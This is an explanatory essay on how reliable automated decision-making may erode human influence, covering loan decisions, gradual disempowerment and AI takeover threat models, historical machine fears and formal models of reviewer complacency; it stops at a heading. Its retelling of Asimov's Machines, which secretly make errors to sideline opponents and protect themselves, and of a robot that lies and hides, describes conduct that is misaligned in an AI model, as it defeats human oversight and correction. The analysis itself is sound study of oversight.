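# Human influence over the future as automated decisions become autonomous and reliable

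## What it means for people to shape the future when machines decide

Automated decision-making is the use of machines to make choices that people would otherwise make, such as who gets a loan or which benefit claims need further review. The machine may make the choice outright, or a person may follow its recommendation without examining the case, which for most purposes is the same. As machines become more reliable and need less supervision, people have more reason to delegate decisions to them, by rule or by habit, and get less practice in taking those decisions back. Economists, lawyers, philosophers and AI safety researchers have asked, mostly separately, whether this reduces people's influence over outcomes, in single cases and over the long run.

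### One loan, four arrangements

In the oldest arrangement for deciding on a bank loan, a loan officer reads the application file, perhaps meets the applicant, and decides. She has formal authority, the recognised right to make or overrule the decision. The bank's directors gave her that authority and keep the right to overrule her. She also has most of the effective influence, which is the degree to which outcomes would change if people wanted something different. If she wanted the applicant to have the loan, he would get it. The directors have less influence because, although they could in principle reverse her refusal, they have not read the file.

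That gap is much older than AI. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished the right to decide from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. They tied real authority to who holds the information, and listed overload and urgency among the things that give it to subordinates. For example, a director with four hundred files to review in one afternoon will sign what the officer puts in front of him.

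Suppose the bank now buys credit scores from an agency, so that a machine advises and the officer decides. Her formal authority has not changed, but a German case shows how her influence can shrink. A lender turned down a woman whom the court papers call OQ after the credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court found that when a score was too low, banks refused the loan in almost all cases. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU, the European Union's highest court, held that the score counts as the automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court was also concerned that if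 only the bank's refusal counted, applicants would have to question the bank, which generally does not know how the agency arrived at the score.

A machine can also influence decisions without scoring people. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI advice to organisations, applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to software that proposes options and frames trade-offs. Such software can acquire real authority while managers still formally approve decisions.

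In the next arrangement, usually called a human in the loop, the software fills in the decision and the officer must approve it before the letter goes out. She keeps her formal authority, which even looks stronger than before because nothing happens without her. Whether she has any influence depends on what she can do before she approves the decision. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, sets a fairly demanding test. She should understand the system's logic and limits, take account of the data behind the particular case, and have the discretion to change the result. Her review should cover every decision, because spot checks leave some unchecked. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) has a similar test for research teams, and adds that the approver must be able to see objections and ask for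 further checks. In an impact assessment that accompanies the draft guidance, the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case from outside banking. In May 2026, Starbucks in South Korea ran a promotion with a slogan, allegedly written by a generative AI tool, that many people read as mocking the country's pro-democracy movement. Seven people had reportedly taken part in a four-stage approval. Some signed without opening the attachments, and the slogan itself was reportedly added afterwards and never submitted for approval.

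In the last case, the machine decides alone. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose system uses spending and repayment history to decide in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit. Nobody looks at the decision unless the customer objects. Parliament has made this kind of automation easier. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that on 5 February 2026 a more permissive regime, which relies on safeguards, replaced a general prohibition with narrow exceptions.

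No employee now influences individual cases. The directors keep formal authority over the system because they can change its criteria or switch it off. Their effective influence over lending as a whole may have grown, because software applies a policy uniformly, while three hundred officers would each apply it differently. The four arrangements therefore don't form a steady decline from full influence to none. The officer loses influence and the applicant loses someone to plead with, but the directors may gain influence as long as they understand what the system does and can still change it.

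### Why a reliable machine is the harder case

Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person approving its steps, and the four arrangements are roughly four amounts of it. Reliability is how often the system's decisions are correct by the standard someone has set. One can increase without the other. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system may have broad permissions and perform poorly on long tasks, while a highly capable one may work under close supervision. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which concerns supply chains, also separates autonomy from authority, meaning which decisions a system may make. A bank that restricted its software to overdrafts under £500 and let it handle those unsupervised would give it complete autonomy but very little authority.

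High reliability also leaves open whether the standard is any good. Say the bank counts a loan as a correct decision if the borrower repays. A system could be right 99 times in 100 by that measure and still starve of credit a town that the directors had hoped to revive. (The measure is half blind as well, since the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.)

Reliability moves decisions from people to machines and keeps them there. People take decisions back from a machine that performs badly. The payments company Klarna gave much of its customer service to an AI assistant, which in its first month handled a reported 2.3 million conversations and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven for human staff. Chin and colleagues report that quality then fell, especially on unusual cases, and that the chief executive conceded the cost-cutting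 had gone too far and promised to rehire. They advise other organisations to promote AI systems step by step, much as they promote staff, until a system does some job worse than whatever it replaced, and then to go back one step. This is sensible, but an organisation that follows the advice will never take back a job that the machine keeps doing at least as well as whatever it replaced.

Checking suffers in a similar way. Suppose an officer needs twenty minutes to check a file properly. If the software is wrong in one case out of five, she finds a mistake about every hundred minutes and can see what her work is for. If it is wrong in one case out of five hundred, she will work about 167 hours between mistakes, more than four working weeks, and her manager will start to wonder why the bank pays for the checking.

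People's effective influence over the future depends on what would happen if they wanted something different. This matters little if machines do what people want and those wants never change. But a bank whose software has matched its lending policy perfectly for ten years has learned very little about whether it could adopt a different policy in the eleventh, when the directors want one and the officers who knew how to judge a loan have retired.

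### A person, an institution, humanity

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They examine it at three scales: individuals, coordinated groups such as companies and governments, and humanity as a whole. The loan affects these scales very unequally. OQ lost influence over part of her own life. If the directors no longer understood why their bank lends as it does, the bank would have lost influence over its decisions. Neither loss would do much to change humanity's long-run course.

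Machines can change what people want, which complicates the definition of effective influence at the personal level. Someone who has followed automated recommendations for years may get exactly what she asks for, and by that definition she has lost no influence. The definition seems to overstate her influence if what she asks for also came from the recommendations.

Institutions can drift from their values without making any single bad decision. Chin and colleagues describe companies that adopt AI-generated strategic plans. These plans tend to aim at things that are easy to measure, such as revenue and market share, until the company's stated goals no longer match what it values. Unlike a company, humanity has no designer and nobody in charge. Its goals emerge from billions of people and many institutions, and much of its resilience has come from those parts failing for unrelated reasons.

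Evidence about one level therefore does not apply to another unless someone shows how the two are connected. Few people can still light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but matches have made people better at lighting fires. So losing a skill need not weaken a person, let alone the state she votes in. Reassuring evidence about one level can also fail to apply to another. By late 2025 three companies supplied an estimated 88 per cent of the language-model services that businesses use through programming interfaces. Each customer might control its own decisions and be free to change supplier, while all of them together depended on a few similar models with the same blind spots.

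Sienicki and Sienicki likewise require a separate argument for each step from delegation to a permanent loss of human influence. They allow that people could keep formal authority while losing effective influence. For the loss to be permanent, people would also have to lose every realistic means of restoring that influence, a condition known as lock-in.

### How this differs from a takeover

People could lose influence over the future by delegating decisions to AI, even if no AI system seizes power and nobody uses AI to seize it from everyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts abrupt takeover with a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human labour and thinking.

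*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three forms of disempowerment that people might suffer in an AI takeover. Domination is illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who decides the training and positions has power over the team but does not dominate it, because the team consents and the coach acts for its good. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter, friends and some meaning. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

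Delegating decisions to reliable machines is mostly relevant to disenfranchisement, which could happen even if nobody ruled over anyone else and people lived very well. Bales imagines humanity keeping a flourishing Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy, in which humans have no say. His definition also distinguishes disenfranchisement from misuse. A dictator who used AI to crush all opposition would disempower nearly everyone, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in this sense because a human would still be shaping the future.

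Bales's argument applies only partly to reliable machines, though. He thinks disenfranchisement becomes plausible mainly when AI systems have long-term, large-scale goals, because a system with a modest goal has little use for control of civilisation. In a footnote he grants that many systems with modest goals might together produce the same result without aiming at it, but he sets that possibility aside, along with the possibility that the world becomes too complex for people to shape. The concern about reliable machines is largely about these two possibilities. It is still connected to takeover, because one of the claims he lists in the case for radical disempowerment is that humans will voluntarily hand substantial power to AI systems.

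Some people doubt that handing over decisions reduces influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online commentary, argues that AI with the right aims could increase people's effective control, and that not handing over decisions could be a grave mistake. The bank's directors are a small example in favour of this view. But they gained control only as long as they could still understand and change the system, and it is much harder to find out whether a whole society could meet that condition.

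### What each kind of evidence can establish

Researchers today cannot observe the full chain of effects from automating decisions such as loan approvals to humanity's long-run future. Earlier fears about machines can show how people misjudged them, but those machines were far weaker. Researchers can use a formal model to prove that, under certain assumptions, a sensible supervisor stops checking once errors are rare enough, but the proof does not show whether those assumptions hold in an actual bank. Social and philosophical arguments address the long-run future most directly, but they can rarely establish how likely a mechanism is, only that it is coherent.

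Experiments are the best way to separate cause from coincidence, but they mostly test individuals over short periods. Records of AI in daily use show what people hand over, but rarely whether they could take it back, because few have tried. Government cases have real stakes and written records, but they usually come to light because the machine went wrong, so they overrepresent unreliable machines when the concern is about reliable ones. Surveys record what people expect and want, which helps in guessing what governments will do but is much less useful for guessing what AI will do. Earlier pauses in science can show that people have sometimes stopped a technology for long enough to think, though under conditions that may not recur.

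## Earlier fears of machines taking over decisions, and what came of them

People have feared their own machines for at least two centuries, and present worries about AI are often answered by saying that the earlier ones came to nothing. Whether this is a good answer depends on what people predicted. Some writers imagined artificial beings that turn on their makers. Others imagined machines so useful that people can no longer manage without them, which is much closer to the concern about reliable automated decisions. In the middle of the twentieth century, the most prominent argument was about jobs.

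### Rebellion

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is the usual starting point, although its creature is not a machine and makes no decisions on anyone's behalf. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Frankenstein Monster*, he is gentle at first and becomes monstrous because his maker and everyone else reject him in horror. The novel is about a man who makes something and then abandons it, and it contains no prediction that later events could confirm or refute.

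The same is largely true of Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. Čapek's robots are artificial people of organic origin who work as servants, revolt, and kill almost everyone. According to the "Robots" entry in *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, he meant the play as a comment on slavery, class, race and social revolution. In the play, people have already stopped having children before the revolt, because the robots do all the work and nobody needs more people.

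Isaac Asimov called the fear that robots will rebel the "Frankenstein complex". The term first appeared in "Little Lost Robot", a story from the March 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, reprinted in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950). The First Law forbids his robots to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In the story, robots at a research station kept pulling scientists away from radiation that was safe for short periods, so the manufacturer supplied some robots without the clause about inaction. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, is appalled. She argues that robots are physically and, to some extent, mentally superior to people, and that only the First Law makes them obey. Peter Bogert, a mathematician, replies with amusement that her "Frankenstein Complex" has a certain justification, but that the company has only modified the law.

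Calvin, the first character accused of a Frankenstein complex, then works out how a modified robot could kill a man. It could drop a heavy weight above him, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then choose not to. She is right to worry, because by the end of the story one of these robots has hidden among 62 others that look exactly like it, lied to her, and tried to attack her.

Asimov nonetheless thought the fear irrational. Aberystwyth University quotes him defining it as "the unreasoning human fear of robots". He reasoned roughly as an engineer would, that people build machines for a purpose and fit them with safeguards. In "Robbie", his first robot story, from 1940, a mother worries that her daughter's robot nursemaid might malfunction and hurt the girl. The father answers that the robot cannot help being faithful and kind, because its makers built it that way, and the robot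 later saves the girl's life. This argument depends on the makers being able to build in the safeguards they intend and being willing to leave them there. In "Little Lost Robot", a customer asks the makers to remove part of those safeguards.

It is also unclear how common the complex was. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction finds little evidence of it in the robot stories that magazines published around 1940, many of which were sentimental about robots. Writers became more suspicious after the atomic bomb.

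### Dependence

The fear of dependence is older than Čapek's robots. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in a Christchurch, New Zealand, newspaper in June 1863, Butler predicted that machines would succeed humans as rulers of the earth. People, he wrote, were giving them more "self-regulating, self-acting power" every day. He expected no revolt. Machines would need people to feed them, repair them and build their successors, so they would treat people about as well as people treat horses and dogs. He thought humans would probably be better off than before.

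Much of the letter is a joke (Butler describes the watch as a small animal descended from the clock), but it ends by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine. Butler makes a real argument here, that if readers reply that this is impossible, they prove their servitude has already begun.

Butler was right that people depended on machines. Britain could not have scrapped its machines in 1863 without ruin, and no industrial country could do it now. But that doesn't mean people had become the machines' servants. Parliament still decided where railways went and how long factories could keep children at work. The engines made none of these decisions, and people kept effective influence over them.

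In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot*, four giant computers called the Machines plan the economy of the world's four regions. They cannot force anyone to obey, but officials follow their instructions because the results are better. War, unemployment and famine have ended. One regional head admits that his job leaves him little to do. Nobody can check the Machines' work, because mathematicians designed only the first in a series of electronic brains. Each brain helped to design a more complicated one, and the Machines came ten steps after the first.

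The world's Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, has noticed some small errors. World Steel has overproduced, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a mercury mine in Spain has fallen behind. He suspects that members of an anti-Machine society are ignoring the Machines' instructions, and he wants to outlaw the society. Calvin tells him that disobedience makes no difference, because the Machines treat it as data and adjust their next instructions to get the result they want. She thinks the Machines are making the errors deliberately, to remove the society's members from influential posts with as little harm as possible. In her view, they have concluded that humanity needs them and that they must therefore protect themselves.

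Byerley objects that mankind has then lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had any, because it was always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces that it did not understand. She is partly right, and her reply is a useful warning against comparing a future under machines with an imagined past in which people were in control. But people have come to understand some of these forces and have changed the outcomes, for example by using irrigation against drought. They cannot do the same with Calvin's Machines, which foresee each attempt to change course and cancel it, so everyone in the story keeps formal authority but has lost effective influence.

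The First Law, the safeguard against rebellion, also produces the dependence. For the Machines it covers humanity as a whole, and they take control because they are obeying it by protecting people. Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands ...", published four months after "Little Lost Robot", applies the same logic with a grimmer result. Its robots, ordered to serve people and guard them from harm, prevent anything risky and sedate or lobotomise people who are unhappy about it. Showing that a machine will never turn on its makers therefore does not show that they will keep any influence over it.

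One official in "The Evitable Conflict" says that his region could manage without its Machine, perhaps less well and less quickly, but nobody in the story tests this claim.

### Wiener, Samuel and the problem of speed

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made an engineering argument for Butler's worry. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) began by rejecting the popular belief that machines can produce only what people have put into them. His evidence was an IBM checkers program that reviewed past games and adjusted how much weight it gave each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

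Wiener then argued that people control things by feedback. They act, see what happens, and correct. To control a machine, they therefore need to know when to stop it as well as be able to stop it. He compared an operator without that knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he gets no sensation of where his limbs are. A learning machine can put its operators in this position because it works faster than they can follow, and because its designers no longer understand many of the stages by which it reaches its conclusions, though they may come to understand them long after it matters.

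He concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started should be sure its purpose is the one they really want. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. Its owner may go bankrupt with a large stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games might likewise win on points with a strategy that destroys its own country.

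Arthur Samuel, the man the checkers program beat, published a refutation in *Science* that September. In extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine is not a genie and has no will. He says that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified, and that to believe otherwise is to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

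*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in *Fortune*, reported Samuel's further argument that people will necessarily stay on top, because teaching a machine to be intelligent seems to take a higher order of understanding than the intelligence it will simulate. Samuel conceded that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently, but he guessed that building a reasonable facsimile of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

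Samuel was probably right that the machines of 1960 had no will of their own. Wiener had prompted this objection by comparing machines to clever slaves who end up dominating their masters. But Wiener's main argument also applies to machines without a will, such as a bottle factory. A goal that a machine derives by fixed rules from its programmer's request may still be one the programmer would have stopped if he had seen it in time. Language models have since undermined Samuel's claim about understanding. Engineers train them on enormous quantities of text but cannot explain in detail how they arrive at their answers, so people evidently can build a capable machine without understanding it.

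Two decades later, in draft comments on one of Wiener's early papers, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified" and were an almost paranoid obsession. He observed that automatic factories had arrived late, because even menial factory work depends on vision, and that computers had handled information far better than Wiener expected. These points about economic progress are fair, but they don't address whether operators can correct a fast machine in time. Another draft in the same file concedes that recent advances in microchips would have greatly increased Wiener's worries.

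On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, began sending millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The staff had the authority to switch it off, but they took about 45 minutes to work out what was happening and stop it, and by then the firm had lost more than $400 million. The case closely matches Wiener's ataxia, though on a modest scale. The loss nearly destroyed the company but had little lasting effect on anyone else.

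Wiener came to put more weight on human weakness. In a 1964 interview, U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness", by which he meant that people were ready to leave everything to the machine because they worshipped gadgets or were unwilling to decide. He thought people were using computers intelligently in about 10 per cent of cases. The magazine also asked whether it was too late to halt automation, a question the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI raised again. He answered that nobody could undo the knowledge of how to build computers, but that societies had held back from using inventions before.

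### The American automation debate

The public argument in the 1960s was mainly about jobs. Wiener, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, had predicted an "abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory labour. In 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution issued a statement on automation and unemployment, with 34 signatories including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. More than five hundred newspapers and magazines discussed it within a year, according to Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed*.

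The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) describes a debate between expansionists, who blamed unemployment on weak demand, and structuralists, who blamed it mainly on automation. The union leader Walter Reuther took a position between them, and moved towards the structuralists as manufacturing jobs disappeared. The structuralists could cite Harrington's *Statues of Daedalus* (1965), which reported that output per hour had grown by 2 per cent a year from 1909 to 1947 and by 3.6 per cent a year from 1960 to 1963, and that ten men could now make as many engine blocks as 400 had a decade earlier.

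Sceptics answered that most work was far from being automated. A writer in The New York Review of Books cited a US Labor Department study of the country's 36 largest industries, which found that only 14 could possibly use computers to control production in the coming decade. Eight of those, like oil refining, already used little labour. In the same magazine, the sociologist Daniel Bell attacked the forecast that automation would break radically with earlier technological change. He called it an "apocalyptic vision" in "Keyserling and Bell", an exchange of letters.

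The sceptics were proved right when American unemployment fell from 5.2 per cent in 1964 to 3.5 per cent in 1969, helped by a tax cut and wartime spending, much as expansionists would have expected. Rough Type's *Technological unemployment, then and now* agrees that the fears of the 1950s "didn't pan out", but describes how the economist Lawrence Summers came to doubt that lesson. As a student he had learned that only stupid people believed in technological unemployment. He later thought that if the stupid people were right, the world would look rather like the one around him.

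Far fewer people worried about decisions. Burck was unusual in separating this worry from the fear that computers would take jobs and the fear that they would make people feel inferior. He described it as the fear that a computer's "neat, clean decisions" would tempt people to stop making the important ones themselves. He drew on an article in *Science* by David Johnson, of the University of Washington, and the psychologist Arthur Kobler. They argued that because a computer takes in people's data and returns a consistent judgement without hesitation, people feel relieved of responsibility and skip the value judgements. A highway department, for example, might let a computer plot a new road from physical measurements and forget to ask whether it would be ugly. They also warned that military systems might react too fast for the officers nominally in charge to make a decision.

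Burck thought this one-sided because it assumed that people would take the worst possible course. He expected competition to prevent that, since nothing would make a company more vulnerable to clever rivals than leaving its judgement to a machine. His argument was reasonable for the computers of 1964, but it holds only while machines make worse decisions than the people they replace. Once machines make better decisions, companies that insist on human judgement become vulnerable to rivals that delegate.

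### The passage that troubled Bill Joy

A passage that became well known in 2000 builds on this reversal. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted it in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in *Wired* magazine. He had found it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and learned only when he turned the page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy regarded Kaczynski as a murderer but could not dismiss his reasoning.

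Kaczynski supposes that people will let machines make more and more decisions simply because the machines' decisions bring better results, without people deliberately handing over power or machines seizing it. He expects society meanwhile to grow so complicated that people can no longer make the decisions that keep it running. By then they will depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide.

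This resembles Butler's argument but adds a mechanism. Unlike Wiener's 1964 warning, it doesn't require anyone to be lazy, since each act of delegation may be sensible. The argument is weakest where it moves from "better results" to "no longer able". People can pay to keep a skill or a fallback that they rarely use, as airlines do when they make pilots practise flying by hand. Kaczynski assumes that they generally won't, but that depends on costs and institutions, and the passage offers no evidence about either. It also doesn't distinguish between switching machines off and giving them different aims. A society that could not survive switching them off might still be able to change their aims.

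### What scholars make of recurring fears

The historical record is firmest on employment. In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, the economic historians Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) reviewed predictions of lasting mass unemployment since the Industrial Revolution and found that they had repeatedly failed. They also found that the transition was long and painful for many workers, and that the gains took decades to reach ordinary wages. They treated separately the moral concern that machines would degrade work and the people who did it, because employment figures cannot settle it.

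The psychologist Amy Orben studied different fears, about how new media affect the young. Her paper *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) describes how radio, television, video games and social media each caused alarm. Each time, politicians turn to researchers for answers, but the researchers start almost from scratch and work slowly. The technology becomes widespread before they have an answer, and attention then moves to the next one.

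Orben's cycle is a good reason to distrust the intensity of a fear as a guide to its truth. It is much weaker evidence that the fears were false, because on her account researchers often never found out. Neither study is about people handing over decisions, so anyone who cites them against the present concern is relying on the track record of fears about wages and children's entertainment.

### Whether the present fear inherits the record

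People who conclude that this fear is wrong because earlier ones were wrong can point to some clear failures. Lasting mass unemployment did not follow automation, and no machine has risen against its makers as in *R.U.R.* Enthusiasts also misjudged the speed of progress. Burck records that in 1957 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty for one to beat the champion in a match. Given this record, anyone who attaches a date to a large claim about machines deserves some suspicion. However, friends of Wiener correctly expected a machine to play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years. One did so in 1983, after 23 years.

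The fears about dependence and speed proved more accurate. Butler's readers could not have given up their machines, and Knight Capital's staff could not correct theirs in time. People did not permanently lose the power to change course in either case, but until recently there was hardly any way for them to lose it. As Wiener remarked, the machines of Butler's day involved only power, not thinking or communication. The computers of the 1960s could also calculate, and when Wiener was asked in 1964 what they did better than people, he named bookkeeping and selling tickets. Machines did not take over judgement during that century, but they were incapable of it, so their record is weak evidence about machines that can make judgements.

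Some warnings may also have failed to come true partly because people listened to them, in which case it was not a mistake to fear the danger. Burck thought the existence of the warnings showed that people were unlikely to overlook them. Wiener worried especially about learning machines that would decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of that decision.

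Credit scoring is probably the best historical evidence for the sceptics, because a machine did replace human judgement. American lenders began to use statistical scores in the late 1950s, and over the following decades the scores took over much of the work of loan officers. But in 1974 Congress prohibited lenders from considering an applicant's sex or marital status, and lenders had to comply whether they used scores or officers. So a society can delegate a whole class of decisions to machines for decades and still change the rules the machines follow. Americans could do so in this case because only the lenders had delegated their decisions, while Congress and the courts that enforced the law still used their own judgement.

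## Formal models of a person who relies on a reliable machine

Congress could change the rules for credit scoring because its members had kept their own judgement. It is less clear whether a person who works beside a reliable machine every day will keep hers. Psychologists were the first to describe this problem, and economists and computer scientists have since modelled it mathematically.

### The operator's task

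*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about the operators of automated industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator mostly to watch for faults and take over when one occurs. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people bad at both tasks.

Vigilance studies have found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making the operator keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over from the machine is even harder than monitoring it. Skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator may overcorrect and make the process oscillate, just when the fault calls for more skill than usual. Operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was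 doing, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge also saw that operators are asked to judge whether a computer's decisions are right, even though it was installed because it decides better than they do. She called this an "impossible task", and practice cannot solve the problem. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

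Philosophers who applied her argument to machine learning called people's tendency to stop watching a reliable machine the control problem. In their view, training does little to fix it, and experts are about as prone to it as novices. People watch a plainly poor machine carefully but stop watching one that is nearly always right, which is dangerous as long as its rare errors are serious. They also don't watch a machine that is far better than any person, but by then it hardly matters. The philosophers therefore advise against using a machine for high-stakes decisions until it is clearly better than a human expert, and suggest dividing tasks so that people keep a part that needs their full attention. However, their reassurance about far better machines concerns only errors, not whether people could still change course.

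### A reviewer who decides when to look

A similar pattern can arise without boredom. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) derived it from a model of a reviewer who never tires and always acts sensibly, then tested it in an experiment with 181 professional recruiters.

The reviewer decides whether to hire a candidate, who is good with probability $p$. A machine gives her a signal $s$ between 0 and 1, which has density $as^{a-1}$ for good candidates and $a(1-s)^{a-1}$ for bad ones, where $a$ is the machine's precision. At $a=1$ good and bad candidates have the same signal distribution, so the machine is useless. As $a$ grows, the signals of good candidates concentrate near 1 and those of bad candidates near 0.

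After seeing the signal, the reviewer works out the probability that the candidate is good by Bayes' rule:

$$P=\frac{s^{a-1}p}{s^{a-1}p+(1-s)^{a-1}(1-p)}$$

A correct decision is worth 1 to her and a wrong one 0. Following the machine is worth $P$ or $1-P$, whichever is larger. Examining the case herself always reveals the truth but subtracts $C$ from the value of her decision, so it is worth $1-C$. She therefore examines a case only if $P$ lies between $C$ and $1-C$.

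Dell'Acqua proved that accuracy can fall and then rise as the machine improves, but he did not put numbers into the model, so the figures here are a fresh calculation from his formulas. Suppose that half of all candidates are good and that $C=0.1$, so the reviewer follows the machine whenever she is at least 90 per cent sure. This happens when the signal is below $b$ or above $1-b$, where

$$b=\frac{1}{1+9^{1/(a-1)}}$$

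She examines a share $(1-b)^a-b^a$ of cases. She makes a mistake only when a good candidate gets a signal below $b$ or a bad one gets a signal above $1-b$, which happens in a share $b^a$ of cases. If the machine decided alone and hired everyone with a signal above one half, it would be wrong in a share $2^{-a}$ of cases.

| Precision $a$ | Errors, machine alone | Cases the reviewer examines | Errors, reviewer with machine |
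|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 80% | 1% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 41% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 10% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

Going from $a=2$ to $a=3$ halves the machine's own errors but raises the joint error rate by more than half. The joint rate then falls and is very low by $a=10$. An employer who cared only about mistakes could solve this problem by waiting for better software. But the reviewer's share of the judgement never recovers. She examines 800 of every 1,000 cases at $a=2$ and about three at $a=10$.

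Her own payoff, which is accuracy minus a penalty for her effort, rises with every improvement in the machine, from 0.90 with a useless machine to 0.91 at $a=2$ and 0.94 at $a=3$, so she isn't being careless. The extra mistakes harm the employer and the wrongly rejected candidates.

The dip depends heavily on the assumption that effort always finds the right answer, which is why a useless machine leads to perfect decisions in the first row. Dell'Acqua grants that the assumption is unrealistic and says that the tension would survive without it. It would, but it could become very small. Suppose that examining a case gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time and lowers the reviewer's payoff by 0.05, so that she still looks whenever she is less than 90 per cent sure, and then goes by what she finds. The joint error rate now starts at 5 per cent, rises to about 5.1, and has dropped to 3.6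 by $a=3$, while the share of cases she examines falls exactly as before. The loss of human judgement therefore depends much less on the assumption than the loss of accuracy does.

A second assumption is that the machine accurately reports its confidence in each answer, which lets the reviewer concentrate on the doubtful cases. If it gave only a yes or a no, she would check every case while its error rate was above 10 per cent and none once it fell below. Reducing the machine's error rate from 11 per cent to 9 would therefore raise the joint error rate from zero to 9 per cent, because she would no longer judge any cases.

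She also has to know how good the machine is. In Dell'Acqua's model, a reviewer who underrates it never decides less accurately, because she gets every extra case she examines right. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested the effect of overrating the machine, using an AI reviewer that checked drafts written by another AI. The true error rate was 30 per cent. When the researchers told the reviewer it was 3 per cent, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft, out of the nine needed to check every line, and escaped errors rose from none to 22.5 per cent. It still corrected every wrong figure that its lookups exposed. An AI reviewer presumably does not get bored, so this supports Dell'Acqua's view that the incentive is enough by itself to reduce checking.

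Accuracy can also fall when the person works as hard as ever. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a worker combines her own evidence with the AI's without accounting for the overlap between them. For example, a loan officer notices that an applicant has changed jobs three times, sees a low AI score that already reflects this, and counts the job changes twice. When the overlap is large, a more capable AI gives her more evidence to double-count and can make the pair less accurate. A worker who allowed for the overlap correctly would never do worse with the AI than without it. Training might therefore reduce this loss of accuracy, which comes from a mistake in reasoning, but not the loss in Dell'Acqua's result, where the person sensibly saves effort.

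### Buying attention with money or authority

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a result by Bastani and Cachon that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. In the loan officer's case, a bonus for each mistake she found would have to cover all the checking between mistakes, which takes 100 minutes with poor software and about 167 hours with very good software.

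Even a well-paid supervisor has limited time. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because AI has made them easier to develop. If better screening halves its error rate, the agency still approves 50% more harmful applications than before.

The employer could instead motivate people by letting them decide. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a principal, such as the directors of a bank, who can give authority over a decision to an employee or to an AI. The AI's choices are closer to what the directors want, but the employee can find out more about the options if she makes an effort. She has less reason to make that effort if the AI will decide anyway, so directors who want it are more likely to give her the decision. They will also invest less in making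 the AI reliable, and may even adopt a biased one.

This result favours human authority only while the directors want her effort. They leave the decision with her because having it makes her dig for information. If the AI comes to have most of the information she could have found, they lose this reason, and its closer fit with their aims is a reason to give it the decision. It is also difficult for a bank to keep its AI mediocre on purpose while competitors are improving theirs.

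### An adviser that builds reliance

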